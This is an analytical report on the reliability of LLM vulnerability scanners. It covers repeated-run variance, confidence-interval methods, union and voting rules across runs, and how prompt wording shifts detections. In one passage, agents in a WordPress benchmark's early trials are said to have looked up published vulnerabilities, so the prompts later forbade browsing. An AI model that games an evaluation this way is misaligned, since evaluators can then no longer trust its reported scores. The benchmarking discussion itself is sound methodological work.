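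The test used ten small JavaScript web applications in which Snyk Code had reported 44 flaws. Tal and colleagues scanned each application five times with each of five configurations across Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, for 250 model scans in total. The configurations' average F1 scores ranged from 64.9% to 75.4%. The standard deviation of each configuration's scores (how far individual runs typically fall from the average) was only 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

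When a configuration found a flaw on Snyk Code's list, it usually found it in every scan, and 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five. Findings that were not on the list were less consistent. Of 161 distinct ones, 80 appeared in a single scan and only 22 in all five.

The scoring rules exaggerate this contrast. A report matched the list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it gave the wrong file or line. An unmatched report counted as a repeat only if the type, file and line were all the same. For example, a model might report a missing upload limit at line 40, where the upload function begins, in one scan and at line 43, where it saves the file, in the next. Those reports count as one stable finding if the flaw is on the list, but as two findings that each appeared once if it isn't. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that a different rule would change the percentages, but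 don't give results for one.

Line numbers can't explain all of the disagreement between scans, since the line-number rule was equally strict for every configuration. Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five distinct unmatched findings, of which three appeared in every scan and none appeared in only one. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one scan.

Counting distinct findings also makes one-off reports look more common than they would to a developer reading a single scan. A finding that appears in all five scans counts once in the total of 161, but the developer would see it in every scan. The 161 findings appeared 355 times across all the scans. The 80 one-offs make up 23% of those appearances, and the 22 findings that appeared in all five scans make up 31%.

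An unstable or unmatched report isn't necessarily wrong either. One of the applications deletes a to-do item by inserting its ID directly into a database command. All 25 model scans of that application reported a SQL injection, which Snyk Code had missed, and Tal and colleagues accept that it is probably a real flaw. In another application, all 25 scans mistakenly reported a SQL injection in a function that looks like a database query but only prints the text and returns an empty list.

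### Scans of larger projects

Three studies from autumn 2026 repeated scans on larger codebases, and they avoid some of the problems with Snyk's count.

In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) scanned the firmware of Caliptra, a security component for data-centre chips that checks whether the other software on the machine is genuine. Their system sends one agent to each file, removes duplicates and has a sceptical reviewer agent reject weak findings. They counted findings in the same file and within ten lines of each other as the same issue. Five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash still produced 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and 3 in all five.

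Caliptra's maintainers examined all 24 findings from the first three scans. All were eventually classified as genuine, although MacDonald and colleagues had to settle 6 of them after the maintainers disagreed. The findings covered 16 distinct issues, so an average scan reported only half of the real bugs that the three scans found together.

MacDonald and colleagues also ran three scans each with two other recent models. Gemini 4 Argon's scans averaged about 23 findings after review and had 35 distinct issues between them, so an average scan contained at most about 65% of those issues. Claude Sonnet 5.5's reviewer agent rejected almost all findings, leaving only three across the three scans, all different.

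*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the language model much less freedom. An ordinary program first compares the code with patterns from past vulnerabilities, and the model judges only the places this program selects. The IBM researchers ran the system ten times with GPT-5 mini on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. The model received the same 8,115 candidates in the same batches every time, so any difference between runs had to come from its judgement.

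The ten scans each reported a fairly similar number of findings, from 125 to 147. But together they reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

| Scans | Identical runs | Distinct findings | In every run | In only one run | Rule for treating findings as the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues, on Snyk Code's list | 5 per configuration | 158 | 134 | Not reported | Same type of flaw |
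| Tal and colleagues, not on the list | 5 per configuration | 161 | 22 | 80 | Same type, file and line |
| MacDonald and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 25 | 3 | 16 | Same file, within ten lines |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 10 | 243 | 56 | 55 | Same location |

The rows are not directly comparable, partly because a finding is less likely to appear in all of ten runs than in all of five.

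Wu and colleagues also report that 93.1% of the 8,115 candidates got the same verdict in all ten scans. This is much higher than the 23% (56 of 243 findings) from the same scans because most candidates were easy to dismiss, and the model dismissed them every time. A unanimity rate over all candidates therefore depends heavily on how many obviously safe ones the test includes.

When the model's verdict on one candidate changed, its verdicts on others in the same batch often changed too. Each batch was one request covering several candidates from the same file. The 509 candidates that switched between "buggy" and "false positive" were in just 153 of the 1,345 batches.

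A single scan could also miss real vulnerabilities. Developers disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in Pillow after the scanned version was released, and five of these were among the candidates that reached the model. The model reported four of those five at least once in ten scans, but a typical scan reported only one.

Running GPT-5 mini again changed its findings about as much as switching to a stronger model. One GPT-5 mini scan covered 79% of the findings from another GPT-5 mini scan and 78% of those from GPT-5.5. The two figures are probably so close because every model judged the same short list of candidates. But in MacDonald and colleagues' scans, where the agents searched the files themselves, 36 of the 44 distinct issues were each found by only one of the three models.

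Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, compared 24 combinations of a model and the agent software around it, running each one twice on a commercial-scale codebase whose flaws were not yet public. They grouped findings by root cause, so two differently worded reports of the same flaw counted as one, and kept only those the model still rated valid when it rechecked them.

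They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings in both runs divided by the number in at least one. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. At the lower end, about two thirds of everything that the two runs found was in only one of them. Galea Curmi and Wilde also report that an average run recovered 68% to 91% of the findings from both runs combined. This sounds better, but it follows directly from the Jaccard index J:

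share recovered by an average run = (1 + J) / 2

The formula gives 50% even when two runs share no findings, so a recovery rate of 68% is much closer to the worst possible result than to the best.

### How a score can stay still

In some tests, scores barely vary between runs. Kaniewski and colleagues compared detection systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt, running the best configuration of each of five systems three times. Pairwise accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.22, with standard deviations of 0.00 to 0.01. They concluded that run-to-run variation was limited and ran the remaining configurations only once.

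Part of the explanation may be that these systems follow fixed steps. They receive one function at a time and return a verdict, whereas an agent can open different files in each run. Kaniewski and colleagues also ran the models on their own computing cluster, so a provider could not change them without notice.

But a steady score can also result from changed verdicts cancelling out, especially in a large test. Suppose a test has N pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and the model gets the first pair right with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. If the pairs vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is:

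√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N

A pair adds nothing to the sum if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds 0.25 if the model gets it right half the time.

A model tested on 500 pairs might always solve 50, never solve 350 and solve the other 100 half the time. Its average pairwise accuracy would be 0.20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 0.01, which is close to the figures for the best system in Kaniewski and colleagues' comparison. The model would solve about 100 pairs in each run, but it would fail on about 25 of those in the next run.

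Their results don't show whether this happened, because they include repeated scores but not how many verdicts changed. Their low deviations are good evidence only that another run would produce a similar average.

The same arithmetic helps explain why results from small agent tests vary so much. If a fifth of the cases are coin flips, as in this example, a test with 20 cases has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points instead of 1. The share of unstable cases also depends on how researchers choose the test cases. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* uses 50 CVEs selected because models detect them only some of the time, so its results can't show how common such cases are in ordinary code.

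The formula gives a figure that is too low when verdicts change together, as they did within Wu and colleagues' batches. Changes in the same direction add up instead of cancelling out, which is how MiniMax's five unstable WordPress cases moved its score by 25 points.

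## How many runs a comparison needs

The formula at the end of the last section shows how much a score would change if someone repeated the same test. Most readers want to know something broader, such as whether one model is better than another at finding flaws in similar code. The result of that comparison also depends on which flaws happened to be in the test.

### Which flaws, and which answers

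Assume that a model has a fixed chance p of finding each flaw, from 0 for a flaw it always misses to 1 for a flaw it always finds. The between-case variance, B, is the variance of p from flaw to flaw. The within-case variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p), the quantity that the last section's formula adds up. With n flaws and k runs on each, the variance of the average score is:

(B + W / k) / n

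The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar flaws. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance this way for language model tests in general. Adding flaws to the test reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs reduces only the W part because the flaws stay the same.

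Two imaginary tests with 100 flaws each show the difference. In the first, the model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in any run, so B is 0 and W is 0.25. The standard error is 5 percentage points after one run and 1.6 after ten. In the second, the model always finds the same 50 flaws and never finds the rest, so B is 0.25 and W is 0. The standard error stays at 5 points even after a thousand runs. Both tests give a score of about 50% on the first run, so telling them apart requires a second run.

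Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the variance between problems and between runs for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so most of the variance was between problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

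Vulnerability detection results can vary much more between runs than that. The same method, applied to the detection and unanimity rates in the WordPress plugin study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, gives a maximum narrowing of about 46% for Qwen 3.5, 19% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are rough because they rest on 20 cases, but they suggest that more runs would have helped considerably for Qwen and very little for Gemini.

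Cost matters too. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per case:

k = √((W / B) × (cost of a new case / cost of one run))

On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem is best when it costs about 88 times as much. A new vulnerability with a trustworthy label is expensive because someone has to confirm the flaw and the fix by hand, so several runs per case will often make sense even when B is the larger part.

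Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated runs, because this may move variance from W to B rather than remove it. For example, if a model's chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. If the model instead always gives its likelier answer, each chance becomes 0 or 1, so W falls to 0 and B rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, but repeating runs can no longer reduce it.

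### Twenty trials on four plugins

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55%, 70% and 65% in three runs of 20 trials each on the WordPress plugins. If the trials were independent and the true rate were 60%, the standard error of one run would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such runs would be √2 times as large, about 15 points. The largest gap between Claude's runs was also 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce it.

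These three runs used the same set of flaws, whereas that calculation assumes a different set for each run. B therefore doesn't contribute to the differences between them, and only the five cases in which Claude's result changed could change the score. Estimating W from those cases gives a standard error of about 6.5 points per run. The best and worst of three runs would then typically be 11 points apart, and a gap of 15 would still not be unusual.

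These standard errors rely on a normal approximation, which works poorly in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. If a model finds 20 flaws out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which allows for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%. For 12 flaws out of 20, the normal approximation gives 39% to 81% and the Wilson interval is similar, at 39% to 78%, so the choice of method matters most for very high and very low scores.

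A bigger problem is that the 20 trials aren't independent, because each plugin was used in five of them and the result depended largely on the plugin. The three leading commercial models found the FormGent flaw with every prompt. No model ever found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, so five failures on that plugin are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. For each plugin, one takes the difference between each trial's score and the overall average, and adds up the five differences before squaring:

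clustered standard error = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²) / n

Here d₁ is the sum for the first plugin, and so on, and n is the number of trials. Suppose a run finds 12 flaws out of 20, with 5, 4, 3 and 0 detections on the four plugins. An average plugin has 3 detections, so the sums are 2, 1, 0 and −3. Their squares add to 14, and √14 / 20 is 0.19. The standard error is therefore 19 points instead of 11, as if the run had contained only about seven independent trials. Even 19 is probably too low, because the method tends to underestimate the error with so few clusters.

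The adjustment can be large in much bigger tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Repeated runs on one flaw also form a cluster. Claude found the flaw in 38 of 60 trials, but treating those trials as independent would give a misleading interval. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs this way made their intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. For the same 99 problems, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

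A test may also contain many flaws from only a few projects. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 CVEs from only eight projects. In four runs, the median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws and 31% of those in C. A confidence interval that treats the 95 CVEs as independent is likely to be too narrow for predicting how the models would do on a new project.

### Two models on the same flaws

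Suppose the two models in this report's opening example, which found 60% and 55% of the flaws, were each run once on the same 100 flaws. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 7 points, so a 5-point gap is weak evidence that the first model is better.

A paired comparison uses more of the information. It subtracts one model's result from the other's on each flaw and then calculates the standard error of those differences. If both models find 50 flaws, only the first finds 10, only the second finds 5, and neither finds the remaining 35, the standard error is 3.8 points. The comparison depends mostly on the 15 flaws where the models disagree. If each of those were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about 30% of the time, so the gap could still easily be chance.

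Pairing also removes much of the error that clustering adds on the WordPress plugins. Responsive Lightbox greatly increases the clustered error of a single model's score. It adds little to the error of the difference between two models, because both missed the flaw every time. If a cluster does favour one model, the clustered formula applies to the differences just as it does to the scores.

Researchers can estimate in advance how small a gap their test could detect. For a paired comparison with independent cases, Miller's formula is:

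smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √((D + W₁ / k + W₂ / k) / n)

D is the variance, from case to case, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. W₁ and W₂ are the variances of each model's results between runs on the same case. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size and a 5% risk of reporting a gap where there is none. The table uses values from one of Miller's examples, D = 1/9 and W₁ = W₂ = 1/6, which describe two models whose chances of success are partly correlated across cases.

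| Flaws in the test | 1 run per model | 3 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 points | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| 100 | 19 points | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 | 8 points | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Under these assumptions, a test with 20 flaws cannot reliably detect a 15-point gap, however many runs it uses. Three runs on each of 100 flaws can detect a 13-point gap, while one run on each of 300 flaws takes the same number of scans and can detect an 11-point gap. Adding flaws is therefore better than adding runs when obtaining them requires no extra resources, which is rarely the case.

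Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is much more optimistic about repetition than Zhou and colleagues. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one run per model needs a gap of 12 points for statistical significance. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

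The two studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' 14% applies to one model's score, where most of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty. In a comparison of two similar models, pairing their results by question cancels most of those differences. Most of the remaining variation comes from randomness in the answers, which repeated runs can average out. Temperature also matters, and Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3. Wang found that randomness in the answers tended to be the larger source of variation at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but on one test of code understanding, the choice of questions mattered more at 0.2. Many current models run only at a default temperature of 1, so Wang's results are probably the better guide to comparing them.

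Repeated runs don't always show which of two models is better, however. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models after five runs per problem, then used a paired method to compare neighbours in the ranking. They couldn't distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 pairs.

### Finding a flaw at least once

So far, extra runs have served to measure an average more precisely. A security team may instead run a scanner several times and keep everything it reports. If the model finds a flaw with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is:

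1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.3, four runs find the flaw 76% of the time.

In practice, p is unknown. Putting the observed detection rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, even though the observed rate itself is right on average. The usual remedy is the pass@k estimator. If the model found the flaw in c of m recorded runs, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

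C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no detection. For a flaw found in 3 of 10 runs, there are 210 ways to choose four runs, and 35 of them contain only misses, so pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The simple formula gives 76% because it can count the same miss more than once among the four. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek and colleagues likewise average over every subset of their four runs so that the order of the runs doesn't affect the result.

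Pass@k should be calculated for each flaw and then averaged, because averaging the detection rates first hides how much the flaws differ. For example, a model might find 53.4% of the flaws in an average run. If it has that same chance of finding every flaw, four runs will find 95% of them. If it instead finds the easy half with probability 0.9 and the hard half with probability 0.168, the average is still 0.534, but four runs will find nearly all of the easy half and 52% of the hard half, or 76% overall. More runs will not help with a flaw whose detection probability is zero, as may be the case with Responsive Lightbox for these models.

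### The Silent Failures study

The figure of 53.4% comes from *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by researchers at AISLE, a company that develops AI vulnerability scanners. They ran 50 models ten times each on 50 public CVEs. The strongest model would be expected to find 26.7 of the 50 CVEs in a single run.

The study's statistical model is a form of item response theory, which researchers developed to analyse exams. *HoF-Bench*, a later AISLE study, uses a simpler relative, which makes a good starting point. It gives every scanner a strength and every CVE a difficulty, and predicts the chance of detection p from the difference:

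ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + strength − difficulty

The constant a sets the chance for an average scanner on an average CVE. The value of p is 0.5 when the right-hand side is 0, and 0.73 when the right-hand side is 1.

A single strength score implies that a better scanner is better on every CVE. *Silent Failures* replaces it with three dimensions of ability, and different CVEs can depend on them to different degrees. A model could, for instance, be good at spotting memory errors and poor at spotting missing permission checks.

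The next step allows for overdispersion, more spread in repeated results than independent trials with one fixed probability would produce. For each pairing of a language model and a CVE, the statistical model draws the actual chance of detection from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and is centred here on the predicted p. It then treats the ten runs as independent trials with that chance. This is called a beta-binomial model. The parameter kappa (κ) controls how close the drawn chance stays to p. The two can differ widely when κ is small and are practically equal when it is very large.

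*Silent Failures* estimates κ at about 6.8. Under a formula in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), the correlation between any two runs is 1 / (κ + 1), or 0.13. Over ten runs, this correlation makes the variance of the number of detections 2.15 times what it would be if the runs were independent. If the predicted chance of finding a flaw in one run is 20%, ten independent runs would all miss it 11% of the time, but with κ at 6.8 they would all miss it 25% of the time. A team that assumed independence would therefore be too confident that the code was safe after ten runs found nothing.

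This result could mean that the runs influence each other or share a cause, such as the provider changing the model. Or each pairing could have a constant chance of detection that three ability scores and a difficulty can't predict exactly, for example because a model is unusually bad at detecting one particular CVE. Ten runs per pairing would look the same either way, so κ can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. The second seems likely to account for a good part of the result. To separate them, researchers could repeat the ten runs in several sessions and check whether the detection rate for the same pairing changes between sessions.

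The extra spread also appears outside security. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that a beta-binomial model also fitted results better on competition mathematics and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

### Forty-one dollars or one

*Silent Failures* set a target of finding at least 45 of the 50 CVEs with a probability of at least 80%. Reaching it by repeatedly running the model that performed best in a single run cost $41, while a mixture of cheap models reached it for less than $1.

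The number of runs needed to reach such a target depends heavily on how much the flaws vary in difficulty. In the example with equal chances of 53.4%, four runs on 50 flaws would be enough. In the example with an easy half and a hard half, ten would be needed. Most of the later runs would be on flaws that the model is bad at finding, and a different model might find some of those easily.

But the comparison changes both the price and the variety of the models, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from each. *HoF-Bench* gives a better idea of the effect of variety alone. One run from each of four models found an expected 68 of the 95 CVEs, against 65 for four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Twelve runs spread across three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66, about half the $128 for the four Luna runs. That saving is far smaller than the factor of more than 40 in *Silent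 Failures*.

Part of that contrast may come from the choice of CVEs. *Silent Failures* kept only CVEs with unstable results. This removed easy flaws, which makes a single scan look less reliable than it would be on ordinary code, and flaws that no model finds, which makes repetition look more effective. *HoF-Bench* did not filter its 95 CVEs this way, but AISLE's own system had discovered all of them, so they also leave out flaws that system has missed. Even without that filter, when a model found a CVE in at least one of four runs, it missed it in at least one other run 62% of the time.

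The reliability target in *Silent Failures* also sets no limit on false alarms. Ten runs of each of 50 models on each of 50 CVEs account for all 25,000 trials in the study, so none tested patched code. A mixture of models that flagged everything would reach the target on its first scan. *HoF-Bench* states that it, too, measures only how many known flaws the models recover. It does count the reports a reviewer would have to read after duplicates are removed, which came to between 3.4 and 4.1 for each CVE found.

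### Keeping every report or taking a vote

Taking the union of several runs means keeping every report that appears in at least one of them. This increases false alarms and detections according to the same formula. If a scanner wrongly flags a safe function with probability f in each run, the probability that it flags the function at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Majority voting keeps a report only if more than half of the runs include it.

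*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives realistic flagging rates for current models. On a set of 150 labelled pieces of code, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 flagged 82.1% of the vulnerable ones and 15.3% of the safe ones. The table shows the expected results of three runs at those rates on 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, assuming the runs are independent.

| Rule | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
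|---|---|---|
| One run | 8.2 of 10 | 151 of 990 |
| Any of three runs (union) | 9.9 of 10 | 388 of 990 |
| At least two of three (majority) | 9.2 of 10 | 62 of 990 |
| All three | 5.5 of 10 | 4 of 990 |

On these figures, majority voting improves on a single run in both columns, while the union finds less than one more flaw than voting and produces over 300 more false alarms. Voting would help less in real runs, because some mistakes recur every time. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports that every model it tested wrongly flagged some of the same safe samples, so a vote among those models would not remove these errors. If the scanner always flagged 10% of safe functions and its other false alarms were random, a majority vote would reduce the rate from 15.3% to 11%, not to 6%.

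Voting can also throw away real detections. It raises the detection rate for flaws that the model finds more than half the time and lowers it for those found less often. Take the earlier example of a model that finds half the flaws with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.168. A single run finds 53% of them, and a majority of three runs finds 52%, because the small gain on the easy flaws doesn't make up for the loss on the hard ones. The union of three runs finds 71%. With many more runs, voting would find nearly all the easy flaws and miss nearly all the hard ones.

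The repeated scans in the previous section show both effects. A vote would have discarded few of Tal and colleagues' findings that were on Snyk Code's list, since most of those appeared in every scan. But it would probably have removed most of the four real vulnerabilities that GPT-5 mini found in Pillow, because a typical scan reported only one of them.

Which rule is better also depends on whether the extra reports are genuine. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found high false discovery rates for many specialised detectors on real projects, and a union would collect more of those false reports. But the extra reports may also be genuine. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on bugs of all kinds, not just security flaws, and compared their reports with the bugs developers later fixed. At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched, but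 a panel of other models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched ones to be real bugs. For reports like these, the main drawback of a union is the time people spend reading them.

Reading the reports can take considerable time, since medium-effort runs of GPT-5.6 Luna over *PROBE*'s 20 projects averaged 2,774 reports per run. Models that made more reports recovered a larger share of the fixed bugs, almost in proportion, while the share of reports that matched a fixed bug barely changed. A system that pools ten runs therefore has a built-in advantage over one that runs once. A fair comparison gives both the same number of runs, or the same budget, and counts each system's false alarms.

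## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

The previous section covered runs that all used the same prompt, but two teams testing one model on the same code will usually write different prompts. Their scores may then differ because of the wording, because one prompt contains more information, or both.

### What a new prompt alters

| Change | Example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You are an expert" becomes "Act as an expert" | Only the wording |
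| Role | Adding "You are a security expert" | The point of view, and perhaps how suspicious the model is |
| Request for reasoning | Adding "Let's think step by step" | How much the model works out before its verdict |
| Worked examples | Adding a vulnerable function, its patch and an explanation | What the model knows about the flaw and the expected answer |
| Hint | Naming the type of flaw | How much the model has to search for |

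Paraphrasing is the only change to a prompt that leaves the task the same. If naming the type of flaw raises a score, part of the gain comes from the added information, which a tester who doesn't know the answer in advance can't supply. The long prompt described in the first section is an extreme case because it marks the lines relevant to the flaw.

### Paraphrases

A trivial change to the prompt can flip a model's answer. In one example from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked a multiple-choice question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but switched to chickens when the heading "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS".

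*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for penetration testing, in which an authorised tester attacks a running system to find its weaknesses. In one task, models must work out which known vulnerabilities apply to the target. When the affected versions of ThinkPHP, a web framework, were written with "≤" signs as a range from 5.0.0 to 5.0.23, models wrongly placed version 5.0.20 outside it. They got it right when a plain sentence gave the same range. Misread version ranges made up about half of the errors observed in this task.

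Yang and colleagues also tested paraphrasing more systematically by rewriting each of their prompt templates once. Two of them checked that the meaning had stayed the same. They ran both versions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. Across 24 scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.032. The largest was a fall from 0.41 to 0.25 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall when it gathered possible weaknesses. The study's main conclusions held with either wording.

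This is decent evidence that a careful rewording typically moves a score by a few points, but much weaker evidence about the worst case. If one in five reasonable wordings sharply lowered a particular model's score, a test with a single paraphrase would miss the problem 80% of the time.

We can roughly estimate from the average change how much results would vary across several wordings. Two random draws from a normal distribution are 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, so an average change of 0.032 implies a standard deviation of about 0.028. The best and worst of ten wordings would then typically be about 0.09 apart. Some of that gap would be run-to-run variation, because the models ran at temperature 0.7.

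### Roles, reasoning and worked examples

Ullah and colleagues tried 17 prompt templates on 48 short programs, half vulnerable and half patched. Each template named the type of flaw to look for, so even the simplest one contained a hint. The table shows the number of correct answers for seven of the templates.

| Template | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 (chat) | Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27 | 26 | 22 | 29 |
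| "Helpful assistant" role | 30 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| "Security expert" role | 28 | 28 | 22 | 24 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 34 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| Expert role and review procedure | 41 | 33 | 28 | 20 |
| Definition of the flaw | 38 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| Worked example of the same flaw type | 36 | 30 | 31 | 27 |

(GPT-3.5 left one program unanswered with each of the two reasoning prompts, and Code Llama left two unanswered with the review procedure.)

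A model that always gave the same verdict would get 24 right, so GPT-4 looked barely better than guessing when asked the plain question. With its four best templates, which all included worked examples, it got 43 right.

Roles made little difference on their own. The review procedure helped GPT-4 more than any other addition in the table, but it gave Code Llama its worst result. The procedure copies how human experts work, starting with an overview of the code, then picking out the risky parts and checking each in detail.

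These models date from 2023, and many current ones reason before answering without being asked. Asking them to reason might still help. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, nine models ranked a system's weaknesses by which to attack next and were scored on their agreement with human experts. Step-by-step instructions raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.31. DeepSeek-R1, which was built to reason before answering, gained the most, rising from 0.32 to 0.55.

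The same test separates the effect of prompting for reasoning from the effect of providing information. In another version of the prompt, the models were told the correct aim of the next step, such as logging in as an administrator. The average rose to 0.50, and all nine models improved. The step-by-step instructions had helped only four models and made four others slightly worse.

### Naming the flaw

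*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* compared five prompts on its four WordPress plugins. The shortest reads "Find vuln." Two general prompts request all vulnerabilities in the OWASP Top 10, a list of broad categories of web security risk. Two specific prompts replace that list with the type of flaw known to be in the plugin, such as SQL injection. The general and specific prompts each come in a simple version and an advanced one, which adds a more detailed role and a four-step procedure. All five forbid browsing the internet, because some agents had looked up the published vulnerability in early trials.

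Overall, the specific prompts did better than the general ones, and the added detail in the advanced versions made little difference. The simple specific prompt was best for three of the six models, but MiniMax M2.5 did best with the simple general prompt and worst with the advanced specific one. Qwen 3.5 did better with the advanced versions, and GPT-5.4 with the simple ones.

The ranking of prompts for any one model is weak evidence, because each model made only 12 scans with each prompt and one extra detection raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points. If all five prompts were equally good and ties were impossible, one of them would still come first for at least three of the six models about 48% of the time.

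The researchers defend the specific prompts as realistic, since a tester could repeat the scan for each common type of flaw. That is reasonable, but a tester who knew only that a plugin had one of the study's four types of flaw would need four specific scans. A fair test would compare these with four general scans, keeping the reports from all of them, and the study did not do this. Claude Opus 4.6 and the Qwen models also reported fewer findings with specific prompts, which leaves less to check. One of Claude's reports contained 48 findings.

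### Leading prompts

A prompt can also push a model towards a verdict without adding any facts about the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this in eight models by comparing reassuring and alarming prompts on the same code. They used 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, the patched versions of those functions, and vulnerable Java and Python code from another collection.

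One pair of prompts differed in the consequences they mentioned. The reassuring prompt began by noting that correctly identifying safe code avoids unnecessary delays, while the alarming one began with the damage a missed vulnerability could cause. In a second pair, one prompt asked the model to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines, and the other asked it to identify potential violations of them. Other prompts attributed the code to a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, or mentioned that an automated analysis had marked it as safe or as vulnerable.

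For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of vulnerable PrimeVul functions that each model flagged with the alarming version minus the percentage it flagged with the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged more with the reassuring version.

| Model | Consequences | Verify or find violations | Author | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 11 | −4 | −9 |
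| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 17 | −1 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20 | 22 | 17 | 25 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 30 | 26 | 24 | −9 |

The first two columns are positive for all eight models. Almost all of the effect of mentioning consequences came from the reassuring sentence, which lowered recall by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt. The warning about a breach hardly changed recall, perhaps because models already associate security reviews with that risk. With the other pair of prompts, asking for violations raised recall by 16 points and asking for verification lowered it by less than 4.

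The effect of an earlier verdict depended on how the prompt described it. Mistral flagged less code when the prompt said that an analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE". When the prompt instead said that the code had failed its pre-merge security checks, Mistral's flagging rate was 22 points higher than when the prompt said the code had passed.

These changes in wording did not make the models noticeably better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Across all the PrimeVul comparisons, a prompt that raised recall by 10 points typically raised the false positive rate by about 10 points too. For example, if a model flags 60% of vulnerable functions and 55% of patched ones, and an alarming prompt adds 25 points to both, its F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.64 but its balanced accuracy stays at 52.5%.

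Some of the extra detections were also right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author. It fully identified the real flaw in two of them and partly in two more. One of the functions could crash because it never checks its input for duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 instead reported a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory no longer in use).

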